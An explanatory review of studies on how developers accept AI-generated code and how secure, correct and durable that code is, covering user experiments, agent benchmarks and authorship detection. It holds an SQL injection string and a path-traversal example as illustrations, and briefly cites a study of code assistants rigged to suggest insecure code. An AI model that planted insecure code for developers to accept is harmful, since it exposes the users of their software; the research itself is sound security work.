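# Quality, security and churn of accepted AI-generated code

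## What acceptance records, and how code quality is measured

An AI coding assistant uses a language model to write code for a developer. A completion tool, such as the original GitHub Copilot, proposes the next few words or lines as the developer types. A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Devin, takes a request in ordinary language, edits files, runs commands and submits whole changes. With either kind, someone usually decides whether to accept the code into the project, and that decision is easy to log. The acceptance rate is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown. Companies use it to measure their products and to train their models.

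Acceptance rate became popular partly because it tracks how productive users feel. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, matched survey answers from more than 2,000 Copilot users with logs of their activity. Users accepted 27% of the completions they saw. Their acceptance rate predicted how productive they felt better than any measure of whether the code stayed in the file, though the correlation was modest (0.24). Activity logs cannot establish whether the accepted code was good.

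### Where a developer can accept code

The simplest way to accept a completion is to press Tab, which inserts the grey text shown after the cursor into the file. By then the developer has seen the code, but nobody has run it. Programmers in *Grounded Copilot* (2022) described checking suggestions by "pattern matching", comparing the loops and branches with the code they already had in mind.

Some developers accept a suggestion before reading it properly, so an acceptance may mean that they approve of the code or only that they want a closer look. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), 21 programmers did short tasks with Copilot, then watched recordings of their sessions and labelled what they had been doing. They accepted 34.0% of 1,024 suggestions and spent 22.4% of their time checking suggestions, more than on any other activity. One label, "deferring thought for later", covered accepting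 a suggestion without fully checking it, sometimes just to see it with proper syntax colouring. A little over half the time, they went back to check it next.

Users of Ansible Lightspeed, a completion tool for scripts that configure computers, initially accepted 65.9% of its suggestions, according to *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024). The rate drops to 49.1% after excluding suggestions that users then deleted or heavily rewrote.

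A developer using a coding agent approves edits one at a time or in batches, and a setting determines how closely they supervise. Anthropic's *permission modes* page describes several such settings for Claude Code. In Manual mode, the agent asks for approval before most edits and commands. Another mode lets it edit files without asking and leaves the developer to review the changes afterwards. In auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, a second model reviews the agent's actions in the developer's place, so an edit can be written to a file without any human having accepted it. The second model checks for dangerous actions, not poor code.

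Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts they see but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most of those prompts probably concern routine commands, so the 97% figure doesn't measure code quality. It does suggest that many people approve prompts without reading them, which is also Anthropic's interpretation.

The developer then saves a set of changes to the project's history as a commit. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that 59.4% of the code that agents produced reached a commit. Users deleted or changed most of the rest, and the agents overwrote some of it themselves.

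The final acceptance step is the merge, when a maintainer adds a proposed change (a pull request) to the project's main code. The reviewer can see every changed line, often with automated test results. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and merged most of those without revision. It is less clear how much of the available information reviewers use. Of the 203 survey respondents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 63% compared an agent's output with the requirements, 56% inspected the changed lines, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the volume. Even a careful reviewer can't know how the code will handle unusual inputs, attacks or features added later.

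### What counts as good code

Suppose an assistant suggests this Python function, which looks up a user by name:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

Suppose an AI-generated function builds a database query by joining strings. The developer tries it with the name "alice", gets Alice's record, and accepts the code, and nobody edits it again. Later a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` into the name box. The first quotation mark ends the name early, the rest becomes part of the command, and because '1'='1' is always true, the database returns every user. Programmers call this SQL injection. A one-line change prevents it by sending the name separately from the command, so that the database treats the name purely as data.

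*Correctness* means that the code does what it should. Researchers measure it by running tests, which takes seconds but checks only the cases the tests cover. This function passes a test with "alice" but would crash with "O'Brien", because the apostrophe breaks the query in the same way as the attack.

*Security* means the absence of vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can exploit. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) numbers each type, and SQL injection is CWE-89. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) describes three ways to look for such flaws. Experts can read the code, but this is slow and the results are uneven. A language model can judge the code, but it may report problems that don't exist. Static analysis software can apply fixed rules to find likely flaws without running the code. It is fast and repeatable, but it misses context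 and finds only what its rules cover, so it would report no flaws in the example if the SQL injection rule were switched off.

Egli and Balebako score security only for code that gives the right answer, which is sensible, since nobody would use the rest. In their trial, 2,615 of 3,900 planned model-written samples reached the security scoring, so the scores describe a selected two thirds of the planned samples.

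*Maintainability* is how easily other developers can understand and change the code later. Researchers often estimate it from the source code, using function length or cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through the code), which they can measure immediately. More direct evidence takes longer to collect because it comes from watching people change the code or from counting later changes that fix faults (corrective maintenance).

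*Duplication* means that the same lines or blocks appear in several places instead of being shared, so fixing a bug in one copy leaves it in the others. *Churn* is the share of newly written lines that developers revert or substantially revise soon afterwards. *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024), a report from the code-analytics company GitClear, sets the limit for churn at two weeks. It counts a line as copied only when identical lines are added to several files or functions in a single commit, so it misses a block pasted from last year's code.

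*Retention* is how much accepted code is still present, unchanged, after a stated time, which varies widely between studies. Ziegler and colleagues checked after 30 seconds and at intervals up to ten minutes, while Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed merged lines for at least five months. Long follow-ups usually report a hazard ratio, which compares how likely one group of lines is to change at any moment with how likely another is. A ratio above 1 means that the first group changes sooner.

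Measuring retention takes more than simple counting. Rahman and colleagues checked three tracking methods against about 300 lines that one of them had traced by hand. When the method that follows a line by its number in the file reported a change, it was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 98.7% for a method that follows the line itself through moves and renames. Researchers must also decide whether renaming a variable counts as a change. A change doesn't necessarily mean the code was faulty, since developers edit good code to extend it. They may also leave bad code alone because nobody opens the file.

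Here is how the measures treat the string-joined query:

| Measure | When the answer is available | Result for the query |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | At the key press, approval or merge | Accepted |
| Correctness | Seconds, once tests exist | Passes its one test |
| Security | Seconds with the right scanner rule; otherwise whenever someone finds the flaw | Exploitable |
| Complexity and length | Seconds | One path, three lines: excellent |
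| Duplication | At the commit, or after a scan of the whole project | None |
| Churn | Two weeks | Zero |
| Retention | Months | 100% |

Only the security row counts against the function. Its perfect churn and retention come from nobody having looked at it again.

### Telling AI code from human code

To compare AI code with human code, researchers have to know which is which. The cleanest approach is an experiment that randomly assigns developers to work with or without the assistant. This makes the groups comparable, but it doesn't determine who wrote each line. Participants' acceptance rates in *Reading Between the Lines* ranged from 14.3% to 60.7%, so two people with the same tool can submit very different mixtures of AI and human code. Collecting the human code from elsewhere can make the sample unrepresentative. Egli and Balebako took some of theirs from high-ranking entries on a public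 leaderboard, and every human sample ran without error. They note that little can be concluded about ordinary developers from such a selection.

Telemetry, the log that a tool keeps of its own use, is more exact. Baumann and colleagues used a logger that attributes each committed line to the human or the agent. Their data cover only developers who opted in, and these were early adopters. A line attributed to the human may still have had AI help. In 25.0% of the sessions, the person wrote all the committed code while the agent explained existing code, helped with debugging or did other tasks.

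Most large studies have no logs, so they rely on traces in a project's public history. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) lists the usual ones: an agent's account, its email address, its name as author, or a "Co-authored-by" line in the commit message. Any one of these misses many AI commits. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 850,157 commits by Claude Code by combining methods. Searching for its bot account alone found 28,154 of them (3.3%).

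Many projects squash a pull request into a single commit when they merge it, and *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes that the lines crediting an agent as co-author may not survive. One census counted 814,522 pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, while Khosravani and Mockus's counted only 843 commits. Users can also switch the credit lines off. Other clues can wrongly point to an agent. The rules in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) never rely on a branch name alone, because users choose those names, and they allow for comments in which one agent's text quotes another's.

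A trace can also credit an agent with human work. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 merged pull requests that AIDev, a widely used dataset, attributes to agents. The agent had made substantive changes in 88.9% of them, sometimes alongside a person, and 6.2% were human work. "Agent-attributed code" is therefore the careful term for merged code that project records credit to an agent, whoever wrote each line.

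Mislabeled pull requests are harder to remove from the human group. In a sample of 200 supposedly human pull requests, Rahman and colleagues estimated that 5.5% showed signs of AI authorship that the dataset had missed. Another 21.0% came from automation bots, mostly ones that update software dependencies, but these contributed so few lines that removing them barely changed the results. This kind of audit can't detect a developer's private use of an assistant if it left no trace, so "human" in these studies means "no recorded AI help". *AgenTag* (2026) warns that such contamination can bias comparisons. Most likely, it makes the AI and human groups look more alike than they are.

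Could statistical detectors sort it out? Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, collected 7.8 million commits, removed the signatures and trained detectors to recover the labels. Given one agent commit and one human commit at random, the best detector scored the agent's higher about 86% of the time. But agents accounted for only 5.9% of the test commits, and at that share only a third of the commits it flagged carried an agent label. (A few of the others may have been unsigned agent work, which the labels cannot reveal.)

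The bigger worry is that the detector relied mostly on long commit messages and large changes. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size, its score on the same test for Claude Code fell to 60%, not far above chance. A quality study that used such a detector would label large changes as AI-generated, so it would find that AI changes are large because of how it had labeled them.

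Code from before 2021 is a purer human baseline, since nobody had these assistants yet. But Horikawa and colleagues found that commits labelled human have changed since then, with longer messages and more changed lines per file, so comparing against old code mixes the effect of AI with everything else that changed in between.

### Against human code, or against rejected suggestions

Comparing accepted AI code with human code shows whether using the tools improves or worsens a project's code, while comparing it with rejected suggestions shows whether developers accept the better ones. These comparisons are easy to confuse, but they can give different answers. If 10% of human-written functions contained a vulnerability, against 15% of accepted suggestions and 30% of rejected ones, developers would be filtering well, but the code they accepted would still be less secure than their own. If all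 three figures were 10%, AI code would be as secure as human code, and acceptance would not indicate which suggestions were more secure.

Comparing accepted suggestions with rejected ones matters most for training, because a model trained on acceptance learns from the difference between them. This comparison is also harder to make, because rejected code never enters the project. Researchers can't measure its churn or retention, and can only test or scan it as it was suggested. Rejections are also ambiguous. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) gives two plausible reasons for a rejection, which are that the model had nothing good to offer or that the developer did not want a suggestion just then. The metrics in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) separate explicit cancellations, such as pressing Escape, from rejections where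 the developer kept typing, on the view that a cancellation is more likely to signal annoyance.

Merge decisions also depend on more than code quality. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* attributes most rejections of agent pull requests to their size or to circumstances such as another developer having already made the change, rather than to inherent flaws in the code. Rejected pull requests therefore contain a good deal of sound code, and a small quality gap between them and accepted ones would not show that developers judge badly.

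## Experiments on whether developers write less secure code with an assistant

Developers can reject or repair vulnerable code that an assistant suggests, so tests of a model on its own can't show whether assistants make software less secure. Since 2022, researchers have run experiments in which people write programs with and without an assistant, and experts then search the finished code for vulnerabilities. One experiment found that the assistant made code less secure, while four others found no clear effect. All five were too small to detect anything but a fairly large difference.

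### Short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C

The main evidence of harm is *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 47 people, two thirds of them undergraduates and 15% professionals. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant built on codex-davinci-002, an early OpenAI code model, and 14 to work without one. Everyone had up to two hours, could search the web and knew the problems involved security. The assistant was in a separate panel, so participants accepted its code by copying it into their program. Two raters graded every answer.

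On four of the five tasks, a smaller share of the assisted group wrote secure code:

| Task | Secure with the assistant | Secure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a SQL table (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

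Many of the insecure answers did what the task asked. For the folder task, the assistant often checked only that a path began with "/safedir". The path "/safedir/../passwords.txt" passes that check, although the two dots lead back out of the folder. For the database task, it often joined strings to build the command, the same flaw as in the `find_user` function. Participants copied its output more often on that task than on any other. One participant asked for code to sign a message, added a missing import, wrote tests for correctness and submitted an insecure answer that passed them.

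The statistics are weaker than the abstract's claim of "significantly less secure code" implies. Perry and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a regression that adjusted for programming experience, student status and security classes. The odds of a secure answer were roughly half as high with the assistant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.28 to 1.02 times the unassisted odds, which just includes no effect. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the assistant made no difference, was 0.056, and researchers usually look for less than 0.05. The encryption task had a p-value of 0.018 in its own regression, above the stricter limit of 0.01 that the researchers applied because they were testing several tasks.

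The paper also reports the SQL result inconsistently. In the text, 36% of the assisted group wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others (p = 0.041). In the table of results, the second figure is 21%, or three people out of 14 instead of one, which would make the p-value about 0.3. The experiment is still suggestive evidence of harm because four tasks point the same way, but the control group had only 14 people.

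Most of the secure answers (87%) involved significant edits to the assistant's output. Participants with security experience copied 7% of its outputs on the SQL task, compared with 25% for everyone else. Prompts that included a function declaration or helper functions led to secure answers more often, while participants who repeatedly reused the model's last answer as their next prompt tended to keep its mistakes. Participants who changed the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the output is, also did better. On the encryption task, 20% of them gave insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who didn't change it. These results don't establish that editing or changing a setting makes code safer, because more capable programmers may do both more often.

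### Memory errors in C

C programmers manage memory by hand, and a small mistake can let an attacker crash a program or overwrite its data. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list stored as a linked list. Half received suggestions from code-cushman-001, a faster and less powerful Codex model. Three researchers spent 66 person-hours reading the submissions together, without knowing which group each came from.

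The study tested whether the assisted group's rate of severe flaws (types on the CWE list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses) could be more than 10% higher than the control group's. It ruled this out for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). The 10% was the margin chosen as tolerable, not a measured increase. The assisted group's measured average was lower than the control group's, by as much as 22%.

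That average counts flaws per line, and the assisted students wrote more lines (281 on average, against 248). The number of severe flaws per compiling function was slightly higher in the assisted group than in the control group, at 2.21 against 2.09. The assisted students also completed more functions, so their compiling code contained 451 severe flaws in total, compared with 290. An assistant can increase the number of flaws without changing the rate, because people write more code with it.

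The editor logged which suggestions students accepted, so Sandoval and colleagues could trace where 564 flaws in the assisted group's code came from. This is the closest any of the experiments comes to grading accepted code separately:

| Origin of the code | Share of lines | Share of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Typed by the student | 60% | 63% |
| Accepted and left as suggested | 16% | 16% |
| Accepted and then edited | 18% | 20% |

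The accepted code was about as flawed as the code the same students typed themselves. Editing it didn't help much. Students often changed details such as variable names and left the bug in place.

The researchers also tracked one bug in detail. Students were supposed to copy an item's name into the list, but many stored only its memory address, which becomes dangerous once the program frees that memory. This bug was in the final code of 24 assisted students, and for 17 of them it first appeared in a suggestion. When a student wrote it first, the model usually then suggested it too. These 24 students saw 230 suggestions containing the bug and accepted 53, or 23%. This acceptance rate would show good judgement only if they accepted sound suggestions more often.

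Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, also used C, but they explicitly told participants to write secure code. Their 25 participants were mostly graduate students who had never used Copilot. Each had an hour for one problem with Copilot and an hour for another without it. The easier problem was to write a sign-in function, and the harder one was to process a file of financial transactions. Two people graded the answers by hand, because the scanner CodeQL had missed every vulnerability in a set of trial samples. A score of 100 meant they found none of the weaknesses on their list.

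The median score on the easier problem was 81.8 with or without Copilot. On the harder problem, it was 54.2 with Copilot and 41.7 without. Later papers cite this difference as a security gain, but it was far from statistically significant (p = 0.36). Of the 17 people who produced working code for both problems, eight scored higher with Copilot and nine without. This comparison is rough because the problems differed in difficulty, but it doesn't suggest an overall benefit.

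Asare and colleagues also found that participants accepted 85% of Copilot's suggestions on the easier problem and 84% on the harder one. Average security scores with Copilot were 77 on the easier problem and 57 on the harder one, so acceptance rates did not indicate which problem had produced the more vulnerable code.

### Security libraries and web applications

The experiments published in 2026 used later models and working developers. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 professionals through a freelancing site for *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*. They studied security APIs, which are ready-made components for jobs such as encrypting a connection. If a developer calls one with the wrong settings, the program can run normally but provide no protection.

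Each developer did one Java task with Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a different one without it. They had two hours for both tasks and knew the researchers would grade correctness and security. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a desktop program read a user's Gmail account through OAuth, a system that grants access without revealing the user's password.

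Copilot helped people produce working code. Everyone completed the connection task, taking an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without it. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers succeeded with Copilot and 10 of 22 without it (p = 0.007 after adjusting for background).

Security was poor in both groups. No solution was fully secure, and most of the mistakes were equally common with and without Copilot:

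| Mistake | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| *Connection task* | | |
| Old or unspecified version of the encryption protocol | 19 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Accepts any server's certificate as genuine | 2 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Never checks that the certificate matches the server's name | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| *Gmail task* | | |
| No check that a reply belongs to the user's own session | All | All |
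| No authentication of Google's server | All | All |
| No proof that the program finishing the login also started it | All | All |
| Login sent over an unencrypted connection | 2 people | None |

In both groups, developers on the Gmail task also left the program's secret key in the code or in an unencrypted file. Everyone who saved access tokens, which let a program use the account, saved them unencrypted.

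These figures don't establish that Copilot is harmless. Where every solution has the same mistake, the experiment can't detect harm, and a benefit would appear only if Copilot prompted someone to add the missing protection.

The developers rarely asked Copilot for secure code. Seven mentioned security in a prompt, and five had copied the wording from the task description. One of the other two asked for a security review, received sensible advice about storing credentials and finished without acting on it. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert and still got code with all three connection mistakes. Copilot fixed the most serious one when asked to double-check the code.

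Mousavi and colleagues then tried a similar request themselves, reopening 38 of the chat sessions and asking Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected the protocol version in 13 of 14 cases and the missing name check in 42%. On the Gmail task, it gave general advice about protecting secrets but never mentioned the three protections that every solution lacked. A follow-up request can therefore remove well-known mistakes, though no developer decided whether to accept the changes in this test. Developers who know more about security may be more likely to make such a request. In *Exploring the Role of Security Experience and ChatGPT Usage Strategies* (2026), participants with high expertise more often asked ChatGPT to check whether their code was secure.

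Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment, described in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. They assigned freelance developers to use the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI, and asked them to build part of a small web application in Python within two days. They told everyone to pay attention to security. After they excluded 30 people who had used the wrong tools, 159 participants remained, of whom 138 submitted working code. They scored each program from 0 to 5, with one point for every type of vulnerability it avoided.

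The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one. The gap between the paid version and no AI came close to significance (p = 0.065). The averages hide a difference between types of flaw:

| Vulnerability | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting (a visitor can plant code in a page) | 79% | 85% | 66% |
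| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Request forgery (another site can act in the user's name) | 96% | 93% | 96% |

The improvement in password storage is probably real. Nineteen of 47 people stored passwords insecurely without AI, compared with 17 of 91 with Gemini. A simple test of those counts gives a p-value of about 0.006, which would stay below 0.05 after correcting for the five types of flaw checked. Almost everyone's code was still vulnerable to request forgery, and only four participants said they had tried to prevent it. Gemini seems to have helped with problems that developers already knew to ask about.

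### Confidence in insecure code

Developers in these experiments were often wrong about how secure their code was. Among people who wrote insecure encryption code in Perry and colleagues' experiment, those with the assistant rated their code's security at 3.5 on average, compared with 2.0 for those without it. The assisted group was more confident on all five tasks. Within that group, people who trusted the assistant most tended to write the least secure code. On the folder task, participants with secure answers rated their trust at 1.5, compared with 4.0 for those with insecure answers.

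Many people concluded from this result that assistants make developers overconfident, but the later experiments support that belief only weakly. In Mousavi and colleagues' experiment, participants agreed that they had solved the task securely in 31 of 44 cases with Copilot and 31 of 44 without it. They disagreed in three cases with Copilot and eight without, a difference that was not significant. In Jost and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the security of their own code at 5.2 out of 7 without AI and about 5.4 with it, although the average program avoided only about two of the five vulnerabilities.

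Developers are overconfident about security with or without an assistant, and it is uncertain whether the assistant makes this worse. The general overconfidence matters more for judging acceptance, because a developer who believes that vulnerable code is secure won't reject it on security grounds.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| Experiment | Participants | Tool | Time | What participants knew about security |
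|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | codex-davinci-002 | 2 hours for all tasks | The problems were security-related |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | code-cushman-001 | 2 weeks | Recruiters described a study of code writing |
| Asare and colleagues | 25, mostly students | Copilot, based on Codex | 1 hour per problem | They should write secure code |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot on GPT-4o | 2 hours for both tasks | Graders would check security |
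| Jost and colleagues | 159, mostly professionals | Gemini, free or paid | 2 days | They should pay attention to security |

Differences between the tasks explain some of the disagreement. Perry and colleagues found no clear harm on their one C task, which is consistent with the two experiments that used only C. On that task, the assistant kept returning JavaScript or Go, and no participant copied its output directly. They did find harm on the encryption, signing, file access and SQL tasks, where a popular way of writing the code works but isn't safe.

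The quality of the model's suggestions probably matters too. SQL injection was more common with the assistant in Perry and colleagues' experiment but less common in Jost and colleagues' later one. Newer models may have become better at avoiding this well-known flaw, though the participants and tasks also changed. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) tested 30 professional developers, some with tools rigged to suggest insecure code and some with no tool. According to Jost and colleagues, those with a rigged tool were more likely to write insecure code, so developers do not reliably filter out bad suggestions.

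Security training and experience did not consistently go with more secure code. In Perry and colleagues' pooled regression, never having taken a security class reduced the odds of a secure answer by about as much as having the assistant did. But the professionals in Mousavi and colleagues' study all wrote insecure code, and in Jost and colleagues' sample, people with security experience scored slightly worse than people without it, although those with more general programming experience scored better. The effect of time can't be isolated either. Sandoval and colleagues' students had two weeks to find the bugs in code they had accepted, and many of those bugs were still there at the end.

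In these experiments, telling participants about security had a limited effect because the model received only what they typed. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, just 1% of prompts mentioned security or safety. Egli and Balebako argue that a fair comparison of human and model code requires giving both the same security requirements.

Three of the research teams also graded security only in code that worked or nearly worked, which can make the groups less comparable. On the Gmail task, far fewer people succeeded without Copilot, and those who did tended to have more programming experience. Comparing their code with that of almost everyone in the Copilot group could hide a security benefit from Copilot.

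Sample size may account for most of the remaining disagreement. Suppose an experiment compares one group of n₁ people with another of n₂. The smallest difference that it has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

d = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here d is the difference between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the 5% level, and 0.84, which comes from the 80% chance. For Mousavi and colleagues' two groups of 22, d is 0.84, which researchers would normally call a large effect. The last column below converts d into more familiar terms. It assumes that half of the people without an assistant write secure code, and gives the share that the assisted group would have to reach:

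| Experiment | People compared | Smallest detectable d | Secure share needed, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asare and colleagues, harder problem | 18, split about evenly | 1.3 | 98% |
| Perry and colleagues | 33 and 14 | 0.9 | 89% |
| Mousavi and colleagues, per task | 22 and 22 | 0.8 | 87% |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 29 and 29 | 0.7 | 84% |
| Jost and colleagues, paid against none | 50 and 47 | 0.6 | 77% |

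By the same calculation, Mousavi and colleagues would probably have noticed if Copilot had cut the share of secure code from 50% to 13%, but could easily have missed a fall to 35%. On Asare and colleagues' harder problem, the averages would have had to differ by about 24 points for the difference to be likely to show up, and the actual gap was 7. These figures are approximate, and combining several tasks per person gives somewhat more precision. Detecting a change from 50% to 60% would take about 390 people in each group, more than all five experiments recruited together.

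A finding of "no significant difference" in these papers therefore doesn't show that assistants are safe. The results make it unlikely that assistants have a huge effect on every kind of task. They best fit harm on some tasks and benefit on others, but are also compatible with moderate harm or moderate benefit.

### Coding agents

None of the five experiments used a model released in 2026, and none compared developers who had a coding agent with developers who had no AI. An agent writes more code between human decisions, so the results for completions and chat may not apply to agents.

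The closest study of professionals is *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed 15 software engineers about security and then watched 14 of them use Gemini CLI, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers chose from three ordinary tasks: adding a feature, starting a project and fixing a bug. The instructions did not mention security.

None of the 14 engineers asked for secure code in their first prompt, although they had just discussed security in the session. (One passage in the paper gives the figure as 12 of 14.) Only two noticed a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out. One saw that the agent's code for updating a profile accepted any user ID sent with the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any concerns remained and learned that attackers could overload the service.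 Neither years of experience nor having started work before AI tools became common predicted who would notice a problem.

Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI tools lead developers to think about security when reviewing code rather than when writing it. They had no control group, so they can't establish that the tools caused this, since engineers might also forget about security when writing code by hand. One participant who was satisfied with the agent's output said he would not have been satisfied with it at work. But if the conclusion is right, security depends more on review, which many developers already say can't keep up with the volume of agents' code.

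In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), adding a fixed paragraph of security requirements to the first prompt cut the number of reported security problems by about a third across 400 web applications generated by two coding agents.

Records of real use also suggest that agents' code needs checking. Baumann and colleagues scanned commits for vulnerabilities, using commits from developers who had shared their agent sessions. "Vibe-coded" commits, which the agent wrote, had vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of commits written by humans alone and 3.2 times the rate of commits that humans and agents wrote together. These ratios are much larger than any in the experiments, but the developers chose which work to give the agents. They may have used agents more for web applications, where scanners find more to report, or for prototypes whose security mattered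 little to them.

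## Security flaws in model output and in published code

Researchers can collect far more data without developers as participants. Some prompt a model and check everything it writes, measuring the percentage of vulnerable code in what the tool offers developers. Others scan public repositories for AI-written code and measure the same percentage in what developers accepted and published. Neither method shows how well developers filter out the flaws.

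### What the tools offer

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues gave an early version of Copilot 89 programming scenarios built around the most dangerous CWE types. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable, according to the summary in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*. This widely cited figure does not estimate how often everyday code is vulnerable, because the scenarios centred on known dangers, and the model is long out of date.

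Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built SusVibes, a harder test for coding agents. They started from commits that had fixed a real vulnerability in an open-source Python project. For each commit, they took the version before the fix, deleted the feature that contained the flaw, and had an AI agent write a request for that feature without mentioning the flaw. The agent under test then had to build the feature. The researchers ran the project's ordinary tests to see whether the feature worked, and the tests from the original fix to see whether the flaw was back. They checked those security tests by hand and rewrote any that demanded one particular solution. The 186 tasks cover 79 CWE types, and the projects average 236,000 lines of code.

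SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4 got features to work more often than any other agent tested, succeeding on 57.0% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its attempts were both working and secure. About four in five of its working solutions were therefore vulnerable.

One of these was a password check for Django, a framework for building websites. When an account had no usable password, the agent's code returned an answer immediately. The secure version does dummy work first, so that every answer takes about the same time. Without that delay, an attacker can time the replies and work out which usernames exist. The agent's function gives the right answer for every password, so a developer who tried it would have no reason to reject it.

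These results don't show that agents write less secure code than people. Zhao and colleagues chose tasks that a human had already solved with vulnerable code, so the original human code would score 100% for functionality and 0% for security.

A common reply to Pearce and colleagues has the same problem. In an earlier study, Asare and colleagues built prompts from vulnerabilities that people had introduced, and Copilot reproduced the same vulnerability in only about 33% of cases. Mousavi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that Copilot does no worse than developers. The 40% figure is indeed hard to interpret without a comparable figure for people. But Asare and colleagues used only cases where a developer had already made a mistake, so almost any other programmer or model would look better on them. The 33% also counts only the original flaw, so some of the other answers may have contained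 different ones.

### Progress from one model to the next

Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* extends SusVibes to 200 tasks and adds new models as they come out. Endor Labs sells security tools for coding agents, so it benefits when their code looks unsafe. Its prompt tells agents to follow security best practices but doesn't mention that the code once had a flaw. The table combines its results from February to May 2026 with those that Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, published for the company in September:

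| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Claude Code* | | | |
| Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| *Codex* | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 21.8% | 35% |
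| GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |

Correctness improved much faster than security between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6, with the share of working solutions rising by 33 percentage points and the share of secure ones by less than 5. Security then improved faster between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.1, with secure solutions rising by 27 points and working ones by 9. OpenAI's models made little progress on security until GPT-6 Astra, which gained about 14 points on both measures. More than half of the working code from the best models is still insecure.

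Haynes notes that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were within 1.4 points of each other on the last measure, and suggests that this reflects the difficulty of the problem rather than a weakness of either model. The evidence for this is weak, because each figure comes from about 150 working solutions and has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the close match could easily be luck.

The original fixes are also public, so a model may have seen them in training, and an agent may find them online or in the project's history. Endor Labs looks for signs of this and removes the cases it confirms. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) lists 38 such cases for Opus 5, 17 for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. Any cases the company missed would make a model look better at security than it is.

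The last column of the table also compares models on different tasks, because each model gets different features to work. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by looking only at tasks that all four of their models had solved. Gemini 3 Pro got at least twice as many features working overall as its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on the shared tasks 21.4% of its solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% for the older model.

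Veracode (2026), which sells software security testing, has tested more than 100 models without giving them security instructions. On average, 56% of their answers were secure, almost the same as a year earlier. That average includes every model tested since the programme began, so it would rise slowly even if the newest models were much safer. But in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), six of the eleven newest models scored only 50% to 53%, and the best, GPT-5.5, scored 68%. eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* reports that 63% of answers were secure in Python and 30% in Java.

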